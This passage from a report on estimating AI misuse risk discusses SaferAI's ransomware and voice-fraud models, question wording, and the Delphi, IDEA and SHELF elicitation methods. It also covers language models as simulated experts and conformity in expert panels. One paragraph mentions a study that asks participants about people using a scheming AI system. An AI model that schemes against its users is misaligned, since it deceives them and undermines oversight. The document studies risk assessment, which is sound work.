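The experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of gangs or the harm per attack, than on probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also moved further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. SaferAI points out that this may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A step that works 60% of the time cannot improve by more than two-thirds, while the number of gangs could grow tenfold. The smaller differences on probabilities still matter because they multiply across steps. If one expert's figure is 20% higher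 than another's at each of six steps, the first expert's overall success rate is about three times as high.

Their discussion suggests another reason why they disagreed about the number of gangs. Some thought that ransomware operators kept newcomers out, rather than a lack of technical skill. Operators choose whom they work with, and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new gangs could manage without an operator, at least in countries with weak law enforcement, though victims might not take threats from an unknown gang seriously. AI would save gangs time, but the experts found it hard to say whether gangs would use that time for more attacks or hold back for fear of attracting attention. These questions concern criminals' motives and business arrangements, but SaferAI had recruited its panel for expertise in cybersecurity.

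SaferAI's starting figure of 700 relies partly on the number of partners in the ransomware operation LockBit, which had about 190 before law enforcement disrupted it in 2024. Police would have been the obvious people to ask about this figure, because investigators who have seen such an operation's records may know how many of the partners were ten-person gangs. Companies that trace cryptocurrency could check this by counting how many separate groups receive ransoms.

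The panel also had no negotiators or insurers. The probability that the victim pays was one of those the panel disagreed on most, because nobody knew whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at extortion. Neither benchmark tests negotiation. People who handle ransom demands for a living would at least know why some companies pay and others refuse.

SaferAI could have divided the 50 estimates by profession. Police would have received the 10 about gangs and attacks, security engineers the 25 about technical steps, and negotiators and insurers the 15 about payment, ransom size and recovery costs. Murray and colleagues prefer to keep the same people throughout, because working on one factor helps with the others. For example, someone who has thought about how much faster AI makes an attack can better judge how many attacks a gang will attempt. Police officers would also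 need someone to explain what each benchmark task implies about a model's abilities. A reasonable compromise would be to have everyone discuss the whole chain but each profession estimate only its own part.

In biology, no single profession could cover even the technical questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for biosecurity experts who can interpret benchmark results, weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence. These specialists would also have far fewer past incidents to draw on than SaferAI's panel did.

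### Wording the questions

Experts who agree about the facts will still give different answers if they understand the question differently. The word "attempt", for example, is ambiguous. One source that SaferAI consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which by SaferAI's estimate would mean about 160,000 a year for every person involved. Such figures may include every automated scan for weaknesses. SaferAI counts an attempt only when a gang tries to enter the network of a company the gang has selected, so its figure is 200 a year for a whole gang.

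A usable question has to specify the attackers' skill and budget, how long they have, and what defences they face. For the voice fraud it might read:

> An AI system can hold a ten-minute phone call in a cloned voice and convinces people who know the speaker in at least nine calls out of ten. A gang of five with $10,000 and no experience of this fraud has unrestricted use of the system for one year. The gang targets companies with 100 to 500 employees that require two people to approve any large transfer. In what percentage of calls that reach the right employee will that employee start the payment?

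A question can be ambiguous even when it describes the attackers in detail. Some of SaferAI's panellists argued that AI would help the weaker ten-person gangs most and so raise the average success rate. Others replied that weaker gangs may carry out fewer attacks. Both could be right, because an average over gangs differs from an average over attacks, so whoever writes the question has to specify which average they want.

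The defences matter just as much. SaferAI described the target company's defences and assumed they would stay the same as AI improved. It also assumed that attackers could use the model without any safeguards. Without these stated assumptions, an expert who allowed for better defences, or for a model that refuses to help, would have given lower figures than a colleague with the same opinion of AI.

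"Can solve" is especially easy to misread. SaferAI asked its experts to assume that the model solved the named task more than nine times out of ten and usually failed at anything harder. Published benchmark results can use a looser standard. The BountyBench results that SaferAI used counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three tries, so a model that succeeds in 54% of its tries would pass nine times out of ten.

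The question has to state whether the attackers can try again, because one success in many attempts is enough for some steps but not for others. A gang can have a model write the same program 20 times in private and keep a version that works. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the gang has an 88% chance of getting at least one working version. But when the gang phones a finance department, the first failure may end the fraud.

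SaferAI's definition also implies that models master tasks in order of difficulty, which they don't. An OpenAI coding agent had solved five of 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added up the ranks to get 113, noted that ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the agent as though it could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect, and it meant that the experts were describing attackers who had a model quite unlike the real one.

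Finally, the question needs a sensible comparison. Comparing outcomes with and without AI does not work for harm caused by an AI system that pursues its own goals, because there would be no such harm without AI. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) instead asked participants to compare a person using a scheming AI system with a person using one that does not scheme. It also asked how realistic each of five scenarios was. The median answer for four of them was "realistic" or "very realistic", but participants disagreed substantially about several. These ratings help readers interpret the participants' estimates, because someone who finds a scenario far-fetched may give low estimates for that reason alone.

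### Asking for the total instead

In an online discussion of the nine models, a critic doubted that multiplying separate estimates, as the models do, works better than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. The critic's main worry was feedback, which the models leave out. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence.

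The voice fraud example shows how much this could matter. If AI raises only the success rate, yearly losses go from $20 million to $30 million, as before. If the higher success rate also attracts another 25 gangs, losses reach $45 million. If companies then tighten their checks and halve the success rate, losses fall to $22.5 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the success rate and the number of actors, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that usually works.

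The critic also named developments the chain leaves out, such as drastic government action after very high losses, or software companies using AI to find their own flaws first. Experts who estimate total damage can account for these developments if they think of them.

Krys, one of SaferAI's modellers, accepted that feedback was a weakness but doubted that direct estimates would be better. Experts would have to work out the feedback in their heads, and they often interpret even narrow questions differently. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had said that narrower questions were easier to reason about. Krys also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 that favoured splitting, but conceded that they might not apply to this kind of model. Unlike a single total, splitting also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in deciding which defences to improve.

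Krys's argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions was less convincing. The critic pointed out that experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers already settled when they designed the chain. Krys replied that such experts may have different attacks in mind when they estimate the total. That is possible, but then the organisers need to find out which explanation is right. It helps if they publish other people's figures beside their own. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with its reviewers' median estimates.

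A more elaborate model could include some of the feedback. SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities influence which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for combining different kinds of evidence, and tries one out on AI-assisted phishing. An arrow could run from the success rate to the number of gangs. But the arrows cannot form a loop, so if more attacks also lead to better defences, the model needs separate quantities for each year. Experts would have to estimate the extra links, and Krys was unsure whether adding them would help if the estimates were poor.

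For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts directly for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities. These figures can include feedback effects, but they do not show whether the experts expected more attackers or a higher success rate. A direct question also forces specialists to guess outside their own field. All the experts had a background in biosecurity, laboratory biology or both, and those who knew only the laboratory side had little basis for judging how many people would want to start an epidemic.

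SaferAI hopes to use both methods and to check the chain against the direct estimates. According to Krys, it had not done so because experts require time and money. Suppose the chain gives $30 million for the voice fraud and the same experts directly estimate $45 million. The organisers could ask what explains the gap, and might learn that the experts expected 25 more gangs. The experts would have to give their total before seeing the result of the multiplication, or they might adjust their total to match it. Even if the two figures matched, both could be wrong, since an expert who overlooks a development when using one method may also overlook it when using the other. A stronger test would apply both methods to crimes whose yearly losses are already known. When SaferAI presented its models, it had not yet compared them with data on real incidents.

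### Recruiting the panel

Only about one in five of the experts SaferAI approached took part. Those who can spare weeks of part-time work may differ from those who can't, such as a police officer in the middle of a large investigation. Higher pay would help recruit more experts, but some public employees aren't free to accept it. SaferAI also wanted people who understood both AI and cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues expect people who understand both AI and biology to be even rarer, because those fields have less in common.

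Secrecy keeps out other experts, such as intelligence officers and detectives who have to protect an open case. A narrow question can make it easier for them to take part. Someone who cannot describe an investigation might still be allowed to say that 40 gangs is closer to the truth than ten. The rest of the panel would then have to decide how far to trust that number without knowing the reasons behind it.

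Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people with the best information often have a stake in the answer. These include AI developers and also security companies, which have a commercial reason to make threats look serious and which supply some of the data in SaferAI's baselines. If organisers excluded everyone with an interest, they would lose much of the expertise they need. Splitting the threat into questions partly solves this, because an AI company's engineers can report how often a model completes a task while people outside the company estimate how many gangs would use the model and how much damage those gangs would do.

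## Procedures for drawing out expert estimates

Three well-known procedures for collecting expert estimates about a threat are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework (SHELF). In all three, experts write down their estimates before they see anyone else's, so that no one's estimate anchors the others. The procedures differ in how freely the experts may talk afterwards and whether the group has to agree.

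### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s to gather expert opinion on subjects such as future technology, according to Sackman's report for the US Air Force. The organisers send each expert a briefing and a list of questions. The experts never meet and usually don't know who else is taking part. They return estimates with written reasons, and a facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the reasons for unusually high or low answers. The experts then revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much or the planned number of rounds is complete, and the facilitator reports the group's mean or median along with the reasons.

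Suppose five auditors estimate what share of the voice-cloning gang's payment requests would get past a company's checks. Four answer between 40% and 60%. The fifth answers 10%, because all of this auditor's clients call the executive back on a known number before paying. If the facilitator shares this reason rather than only the average estimate, the others can consider how common the practice is among the companies they know.

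Hanea, Burgman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that feedback probably improves people's estimates only if it includes their reasons (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). They also warn that answers can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate. The facilitator's role is therefore important. Experts in a Delphi process never talk to one another, so the facilitator has to pass on all the important information, according to *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook from OTexts.

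Delphi studies are slow and can be expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, with specialists who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. But a Delphi panel can be very large because its members don't have to meet. Saeri and colleagues, for example, had 272 experts rate AI risks.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion among experts to Delphi. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for better judgements about biosecurity, and SaferAI used it for the ransomware panel.

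*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends a panel of 10 to 20 people. The process starts with a call or meeting where the organisers go through the questions. The experts then have about two weeks to research the questions and send in their first estimates. They may consult anyone except each other. An analyst graphs the answers to each question under code names and sends the graphs to the panel.

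The experts then discuss their answers by email, on a website or in a room. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) facilitated the discussion in SaferAI's workshop, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). After the discussion, the experts estimate again in private and the analyst combines their final answers, usually by taking a plain average, though some teams give more weight to people who have done well on test questions.

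Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test one another's reasoning, and they don't have to agree at the end. The organisers also hold back most background data until the discussion, because experts anchor on it. SaferAI could not follow this advice completely, because it wanted to know how far AI would change the baseline and so had to give its experts the baseline at the start. One expert still seems to have overlooked it, and gave a figure three times lower than the baseline.

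#### The four-part question

To estimate a quantity, such as the number of gangs, each expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The order of the questions affects how wide a range experts give. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) explains that people who start with a best guess tend to add and subtract a little, perhaps 10%, which makes the range too narrow. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about how the number could turn out low or high. Experts are also less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence than when an organiser sets one, such as 90%. The confidence scale starts at 50% because anyone less confident than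 that would think the true value more likely to fall outside their range than inside it.

For the probability of a single event, IDEA drops the fourth question, because few people can say what it means to be 70% confident in a probability of 20%. Wintle and colleagues asked participants to think of reasons why an event might happen and give their highest probability, then think of reasons why it might not and give their lowest, and then give a best guess.

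Because experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level:

lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

Take the analyst who guessed that there were 50 gangs and was 80% confident that the number lay between 20 and 150. To turn this into a 90% range, multiply each side by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. The lower end is 50 − 30 × 1.125, about 16, and the upper end is 50 + 100 × 1.125, about 163. Here is the same calculation for a whole panel, with invented answers:

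| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police analyst | 20 | 150 | 50 | 80% | 16–163 |
| Security engineer | 30 | 80 | 40 | 60% | 25–100 |
| Machine-learning researcher | 5 | 200 | 60 | 50% | 0–312 |

The researcher's lower end comes out at −39, so the analyst replaces it with zero. The researcher's range was one and a half times as wide as the police analyst's before rescaling, and it is more than twice as wide at the same level of confidence. From this the panel learns that the researcher knows much less about gangs than the raw answers suggested.

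This rule is rough. If an expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, going from 80% to 90% confidence would widen the range by about 28%, but the rule widens it by only 12.5%. The error is larger for experts who state low confidence, so their rescaled ranges are the most likely to be too narrow. Hemming and colleagues keep the rule because it is easy to explain and is mainly used to make ranges comparable during the discussion. They ask experts to change the rescaled range in the second round if it doesn't match their beliefs.

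### The Sheffield framework

In SHELF, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, a small group of experts works with a facilitator trained in turning judgements into probabilities. The organisers prepare a dossier of evidence in advance, and the experts check it and add to it. At the meeting, each expert privately writes down a plausible range and then divides it into parts that seem equally likely. For the number of gangs, an expert might put a quarter of the probability below 35, a quarter between 35 and 50, a quarter between 50 and 80, and a quarter above 80. The facilitator displays everyone's answers as curves, and the experts explain why theirs differ.

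The group then has to agree on a single curve. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after reading the dossier and listening to the whole discussion. This is easier than asking people to give up their own opinions. For example, an open case may convince a detective that there are 100 gangs, but the detective can still accept that an observer who had heard only the evidence shared with the group would say about 50. The drawback is that the result then leaves out the detective's private knowledge, whereas IDEA would still include the detective's estimate of 100 in the average.

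Finally, the facilitator fits a curve to what the group has agreed and reads out some of its implications, such as a one-in-20 chance of more than 150 gangs. If any of these seem wrong to the experts, they adjust the curve. The result is a full probability distribution, which a simulation like SaferAI's can use directly. IDEA's four answers define one only with further assumptions, for example about whether the best guess is an average or the most likely value.

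Methods that seek consensus are open to the objection that outsiders cannot check how the group reached its answer, since each expert's influence depends on how the conversation went. Hanea and colleagues add that such groups are prone to overconfidence and to groupthink, in which members stop questioning a view because the others seem to share it. SHELF's private first estimates offer some protection, and a written record of them lets outsiders see how far the final curve moved from them.

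### Which procedure suits a mixed panel

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Usually complete | Code names and private final estimates, but the discussion may reveal who thinks what | None once the discussion starts |
| Discussion | Only through the facilitator's summaries | One round, remote or in person | Long, with everyone present |
| Consensus | The original aim, now often dropped | Not sought | Required, on the observer's beliefs |
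| Time and cost | Three to four months for three rounds | Two to six weeks after preparation, with little expense if run by email | A trained facilitator, and experts who are free on the same day |
| Members without a shared vocabulary | Misunderstandings may last until the end | Members can question one another before final estimates | Most time to explain terms, most exposure to forceful speakers |

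Experts from different fields may understand the same word differently, which is a good reason to let a mixed panel talk. Hanea and colleagues cite a plant health study that used Delphi to obtain probability distributions and had long delays, possibly because the experts could not ask each other or the facilitator what terms meant. A police officer and a chemist may well understand "attempt" or "success" differently, and a written summary may not show that they are answering different questions.

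IDEA is probably the best default for such a panel. It lets people from different fields explain their reasoning without making them agree, and it can handle a fairly large number of questions. SHELF is impractical for many questions. If a group gets through six quantities a day, SaferAI's 50 estimates would take more than eight days of meetings. SHELF might still be worth using for the one or two quantities that affect the total most. Delphi suits panels that are too large to hold a conversation, or whose members, such as intelligence officers, cannot reveal their identities to each other.

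### How much the procedures improve accuracy

Delphi has the best controlled evidence. In a review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Delphi groups did better than simple pooling of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary group discussion in five comparisons, worse in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. These counts don't measure the size of the improvements, and the laboratory versions of Delphi differed in important ways from the original idea.

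In RAND's own 1968 experiments, university students answered some 350 almanac-style questions, and more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate. This is a reason for caution about bringing discussion back. IDEA's designers hope that private second estimates will keep the benefits of discussion and remove most of the harm.

The first large test was in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Australia agreeing to transfer uranium to India by a certain date. Wintle and colleagues scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. Among people who revised their answers after the discussion, scores improved by 23% from the first round to the second. The American groups also beat a simple average of separate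 analysts' forecasts by 10%.

The Australian groups beat that average by 51%, but they answered different questions, which may have been easier. The 10% figure is therefore more trustworthy. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, also report that IDEA performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

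Over the tournament's four years, 150 people took part in the IDEA groups. Hanea and colleagues later found that most of those who changed their minds after discussion moved towards the actual outcome. People who posted more comments and shared more sources were also more accurate, although they may have known more to begin with. Ranges narrowed after discussion, which is less reassuring because people with narrower ranges were no more accurate than the rest.

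In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested predictions of quantities instead of events, and quantities are closer to what a threat model needs. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as air temperature and the density of starfish, and could later check 13 of them. They divided the participants at random into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. The exercise took five weeks and needed little more than a conference call, emails and PDF forms.

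In the first round, the median participant had an error score of 0.042, where lower is better, and the median group average scored 0.032. Discussion then improved the groups' median from 0.031 to 0.027, counting only people who stayed to the end. Averaging therefore produced most of the gain and took almost no effort, while discussion took up most of the organisers' effort. Discussion also improved calibration, with the groups' 80% ranges containing the true value 69% of the time before it and 77% afterwards. An average of all 58 participants was no more accurate than a typical group of five to nine.

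Discussion was most valuable when somebody had made a mistake. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. On the starfish question, one participant predicted 60 animals per two-minute survey, then looked at the data again and changed this to 0.6. A single error of that size can badly distort an average. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group's mean for the same question fell from 10.16 to 0.32 when three members revised their answers. The true figure was 0.14.

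Neither the tournament analysis nor the reef study had a control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their own answers. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to revise their estimates alone, after seeing others' figures, or after seeing the figures and discussing them.

Controlled tests of SHELF are rarer. Its early stages resemble IDEA's, so the evidence for private estimates followed by discussion probably applies to both. But IDEA groups never have to agree, so their results cannot show whether agreeing on a single curve improves or worsens an estimate. Wintle and colleagues call the wider research on this question inconclusive. Since the 1980s most researchers have preferred averaging, but negotiated answers have done better in some conditions.

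The largest gap in the evidence concerns panels that mix fields. The reef participants had mostly ecological backgrounds, and the tournament required only an interest in world affairs. Wintle and colleagues balanced their Australian groups by discipline and occupation and suspected that this diversity explained their high scores, but the questions also differed, so it is impossible to tell. SaferAI's panel came entirely from cybersecurity. None of these studies put detectives, laboratory scientists and machine-learning researchers on one panel, let alone compared procedures on it. Discussion might help such a panel more than it helped the ecologists, because there would be more misunderstandings to clear up, or less, because few members could tell whether a colleague from another field was right.

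A procedure also does not ensure that people use it well. Murray and colleagues checked whether members of the ransomware panel gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation between range width and distance from the group was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One person gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

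### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine scenarios. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, five personas describing cybersecurity specialists and asked for estimates from each one's point of view. It collected only one round of estimates because a second round made little difference in early trials.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A panel that put both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang 70% too low would expect 9% as many attacks. For total risk, the human panel's estimated increase was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

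The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the humans did, but each one's own answers were less consistent. The imagined model could always solve the easier tasks too, so estimates of expected harm should never fall as the tasks get harder, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes did. This comparison may slightly favor the humans, because they saw all the tasks together and could make sure their estimates rose each time.

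In two of the other scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against a large company, the simulated estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. The written reasons mentioned AI tools misleading attackers or getting in their way. But part of the reduction arose because the baseline ranges stretched far upwards, which raised their average, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Someone who read only the final figure might mistake the effect of this change in ranges for a finding about espionage.

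#### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took published tables of AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one figure at a time, and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the remaining figures and descriptions of the agents. They ran the panels on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the February 2026 version of their paper, the correlation between estimated and true figures ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

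The models' errors were also small, at about five percentage points on the Cybench benchmark. This is evidence of calibration that a high correlation alone cannot provide, since a panel that doubled every figure would still have a correlation of 1. When the models had to recall the Cybench scores with no other data, their errors were roughly three to four times as large, so they had not simply memorised the results. Giving them the agents' names and descriptions also improved the estimates, raising the correlation on Cybench from almost zero to more than 0.85.

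This is good evidence that a language model can fill a gap in a table about other language models. Estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware is a different kind of problem, for which there is no table. Lorenz and Fritz also put SaferAI's ransomware questions to their simulated panels, and these were the median answers for attackers with the most capable AI:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
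|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

GPT-5.1's estimate was close to the human panel's, while Claude Opus 4.1 predicted about 13 times as many attacks. The Claude model in SaferAI's own study had erred in the opposite direction, so an organiser cannot correct for a consistent bias. The written reasons would not have helped either, because both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware operators, but gave very different numbers.

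Human estimates are an uncertain benchmark. In SaferAI's earlier study, two groups interpreted the same hacking exercises differently, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within five points of one group, so it was far from the other. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about half the scientists' figure. In general, the models' estimates were close to those of human experts near known baselines and diverged when the models had to extrapolate. Threat modeling mostly requires extrapolation, although newer AI models may do it better than these two, which date from 2025.

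#### Personas and professions

The evidence so far suggests that giving a model different personas changes its estimates rather little, although personas are meant to bring in different points of view, as real specialists would. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialist personas with identical superforecasters on the earlier hacking exercises, the results moved by only two to three points.

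A panel of five personas is closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat disagreement between base models and the spread of first-round estimates as better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final estimates.

These studies didn't test whether a persona reproduces the way its profession thinks. All the personas in the ransomware panels worked in security: a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. A proper test would put the same questions to real detectives, insurers and security engineers, and check whether the personas differ from one another in the same direction and by as much as the real experts do. Even a persona that passed would be limited to its model's training data and the briefing. It could not supply what an investigator remembers from unpublished cases,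 which is the main reason to invite an investigator.

Simulated panels may be more useful for checking questions than for answering them. SaferAI's worksheet for the ransom question listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000, as SaferAI had intended, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On Claude Opus 4.1, the one persona that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 to be closer to the others after being told that it was unusually high. The one that had read it correctly on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and wrote that the others had probably understood the question differently.

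When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Their GPT-5.1 run of the whole ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11. According to Murray and colleagues, a human panel takes weeks or months. Organisers can therefore test every question on several models and fix the ambiguous ones before asking experts.

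## Deference and conformity when fields meet

When experts discuss a threat and then estimate again, their answers usually move closer together. They may have learned from one another, or deferred to the most senior person or the majority. In the reef and tournament studies, researchers could check the new answers against the truth. Nobody can do this for a cyberattack that has not happened, so it matters why people changed their minds.

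Deference means moving one's estimate towards another person's because of who they are or how many agree, rather than because of their evidence. A mixed panel needs it. Suppose a machine-learning researcher tells a chemist that a model's score on a chemistry benchmark is too high because some of the questions appeared in the model's training data. The chemist can't check this but should probably accept it, since judging benchmarks is the researcher's job and others in the field could catch a mistake. But the chemist has no such reason to accept the researcher's opinion on whether an amateur could carry out a difficult reaction, and the researcher should defer to the chemist on that question.

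Deference to rank is harder to justify, because a senior person may know little about the particular question. Junior people often defer anyway. In *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, most of the trainee doctors interviewed gave inexperience or lack of confidence as a reason for not speaking up when more experienced clinicians led a decision.

Confidence is useful evidence only if confident people are right more often. Even then, a panel may misread it. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that members of small groups tend to match one another's expressed confidence. This makes it harder to tell who knows more.

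Secrecy is a particular problem for threat models. An official who says "we have seen intelligence" may well know more than anyone else in the room, but the others cannot judge how good the intelligence is or whether it answers the question. The organisers could ask what the official would have estimated without it. If the answer is 20 gangs, and the official now says 60, the panel at least knows how much of the estimate depends on the secret material. The organisers could also ask whether two officials who agree have read the same report, because their agreement adds little if they have.

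The same caution applies to any majority. Agreement among ten experts is strong evidence if they reached their answers separately, but not if they copied one another. People can also pay too little attention to how many others hold an opinion. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe research in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight. An expert who never changes an estimate is therefore not necessarily a good independent thinker.

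### How a panel can converge on a wrong answer

Experts from different fields may conform by anchoring on the first number given. They may also form an information cascade, where people sensibly follow those who spoke before them and so stop contributing what they know themselves.

Suppose 15 experts answer a yes-or-no question aloud, one after another, and each has separate evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two both say yes, a third expert whose own evidence points to no has two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no, and reasonably says yes. Everyone after that is in the same position. The first two are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two experts start afresh. The panel therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58). If all 15 had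 written down their answers first, the majority would have been wrong only 5% of the time.

The panel in this example uses only two people's evidence and wastes the rest, even though nobody gives in to pressure or makes a reasoning error.

The people who speak first may not be the best informed. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports an experiment in which people who needed less evidence before deciding tended to decide first when they worked in pairs, which limited the pair's accuracy. The quickest speaker on a panel could limit its accuracy in the same way.

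Discussion can also concentrate on what everybody already knows. Suppose each of five panellists has a 30% chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know. A fact known to all five will come up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but a fact known only to the detective will come up 30% of the time. This is a serious loss for a panel that brings fields together to learn facts that only one member knows.

### Status as a guide to accuracy

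Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can tell which of their colleagues will give the best estimates. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The experts described their training and experience to one another, and each then privately rated everyone's expertise, including their own, from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their field, discussed the answers, and answered again in private.

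The participants agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, although in some workshops most people had just met and had heard introductions of only about a minute. But the ratings did not reliably predict who would be right. The correlation between status and the size of a person's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that people with higher status tended to make smaller errors.

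Status may still be of some use as a guide to accuracy. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a weak link, and before discussion, higher status went with smaller errors in four of the six workshops. Still, a panel would usually have done better by averaging everybody's second answers than by adopting its most respected member's first estimate. The average was about as accurate or better in five workshops, and slightly less accurate in the other.

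The participants in each workshop also came from related fields, so the results cast doubt on whether a famous virologist will estimate better than a less famous one, but not on whether a virologist knows more about viruses than a police officer does. Burgman and colleagues note that experts, within their own field, generally do better than lay people.

### Unequal experts with equal weight

People can also defer too little to someone who is better at the task. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) found in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* that partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one was clearly more able.

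Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes an experiment in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on a visual task, which each pair did 256 times. Each man watched a screen during two short intervals, decided in which one a faint target had appeared, and stated how confident he was. When the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision. The better partners were right in about 70% of disagreements, so they should have taken the other man's answer about 30% of the time, but they took it more than 40% of the time. The weaker partners were right in about 30% of disagreements but gave way in only about half. The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, and when they paid for correct decisions.

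A visual task is very different from estimating the number of criminal gangs, and the men could not argue for their answers. But the members of a mixed panel differ even more in competence, and those differences change from one question to the next. If a fraud investigator's estimates are typically off by ten percentage points and an outsider's by 30, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two will typically be off by about 16, so the panel would do better to use the investigator's estimate alone.

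This seems to conflict with the workshops, where an equally weighted average did well. But Mahmoodi and colleagues had measured who was better, whereas the workshop participants had only reputations to go on. A panel needs a reason to think one member knows more about the question before it gives that member more weight.

How people communicate confidence also matters. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes earlier experiments in which pairs with similar ability outperformed the better partner working alone, while very unequal pairs did not. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the harm from a weaker partner disappeared when pairs expressed confidence through a non-verbal system supplied by the experimenters instead of talking freely. But this system also reduced the benefit for well-matched pairs. The ranges and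 confidence levels that IDEA collects may help unequal experts for a similar reason, though these experiments did not test them.

### Numbers alone and numbers with reasons

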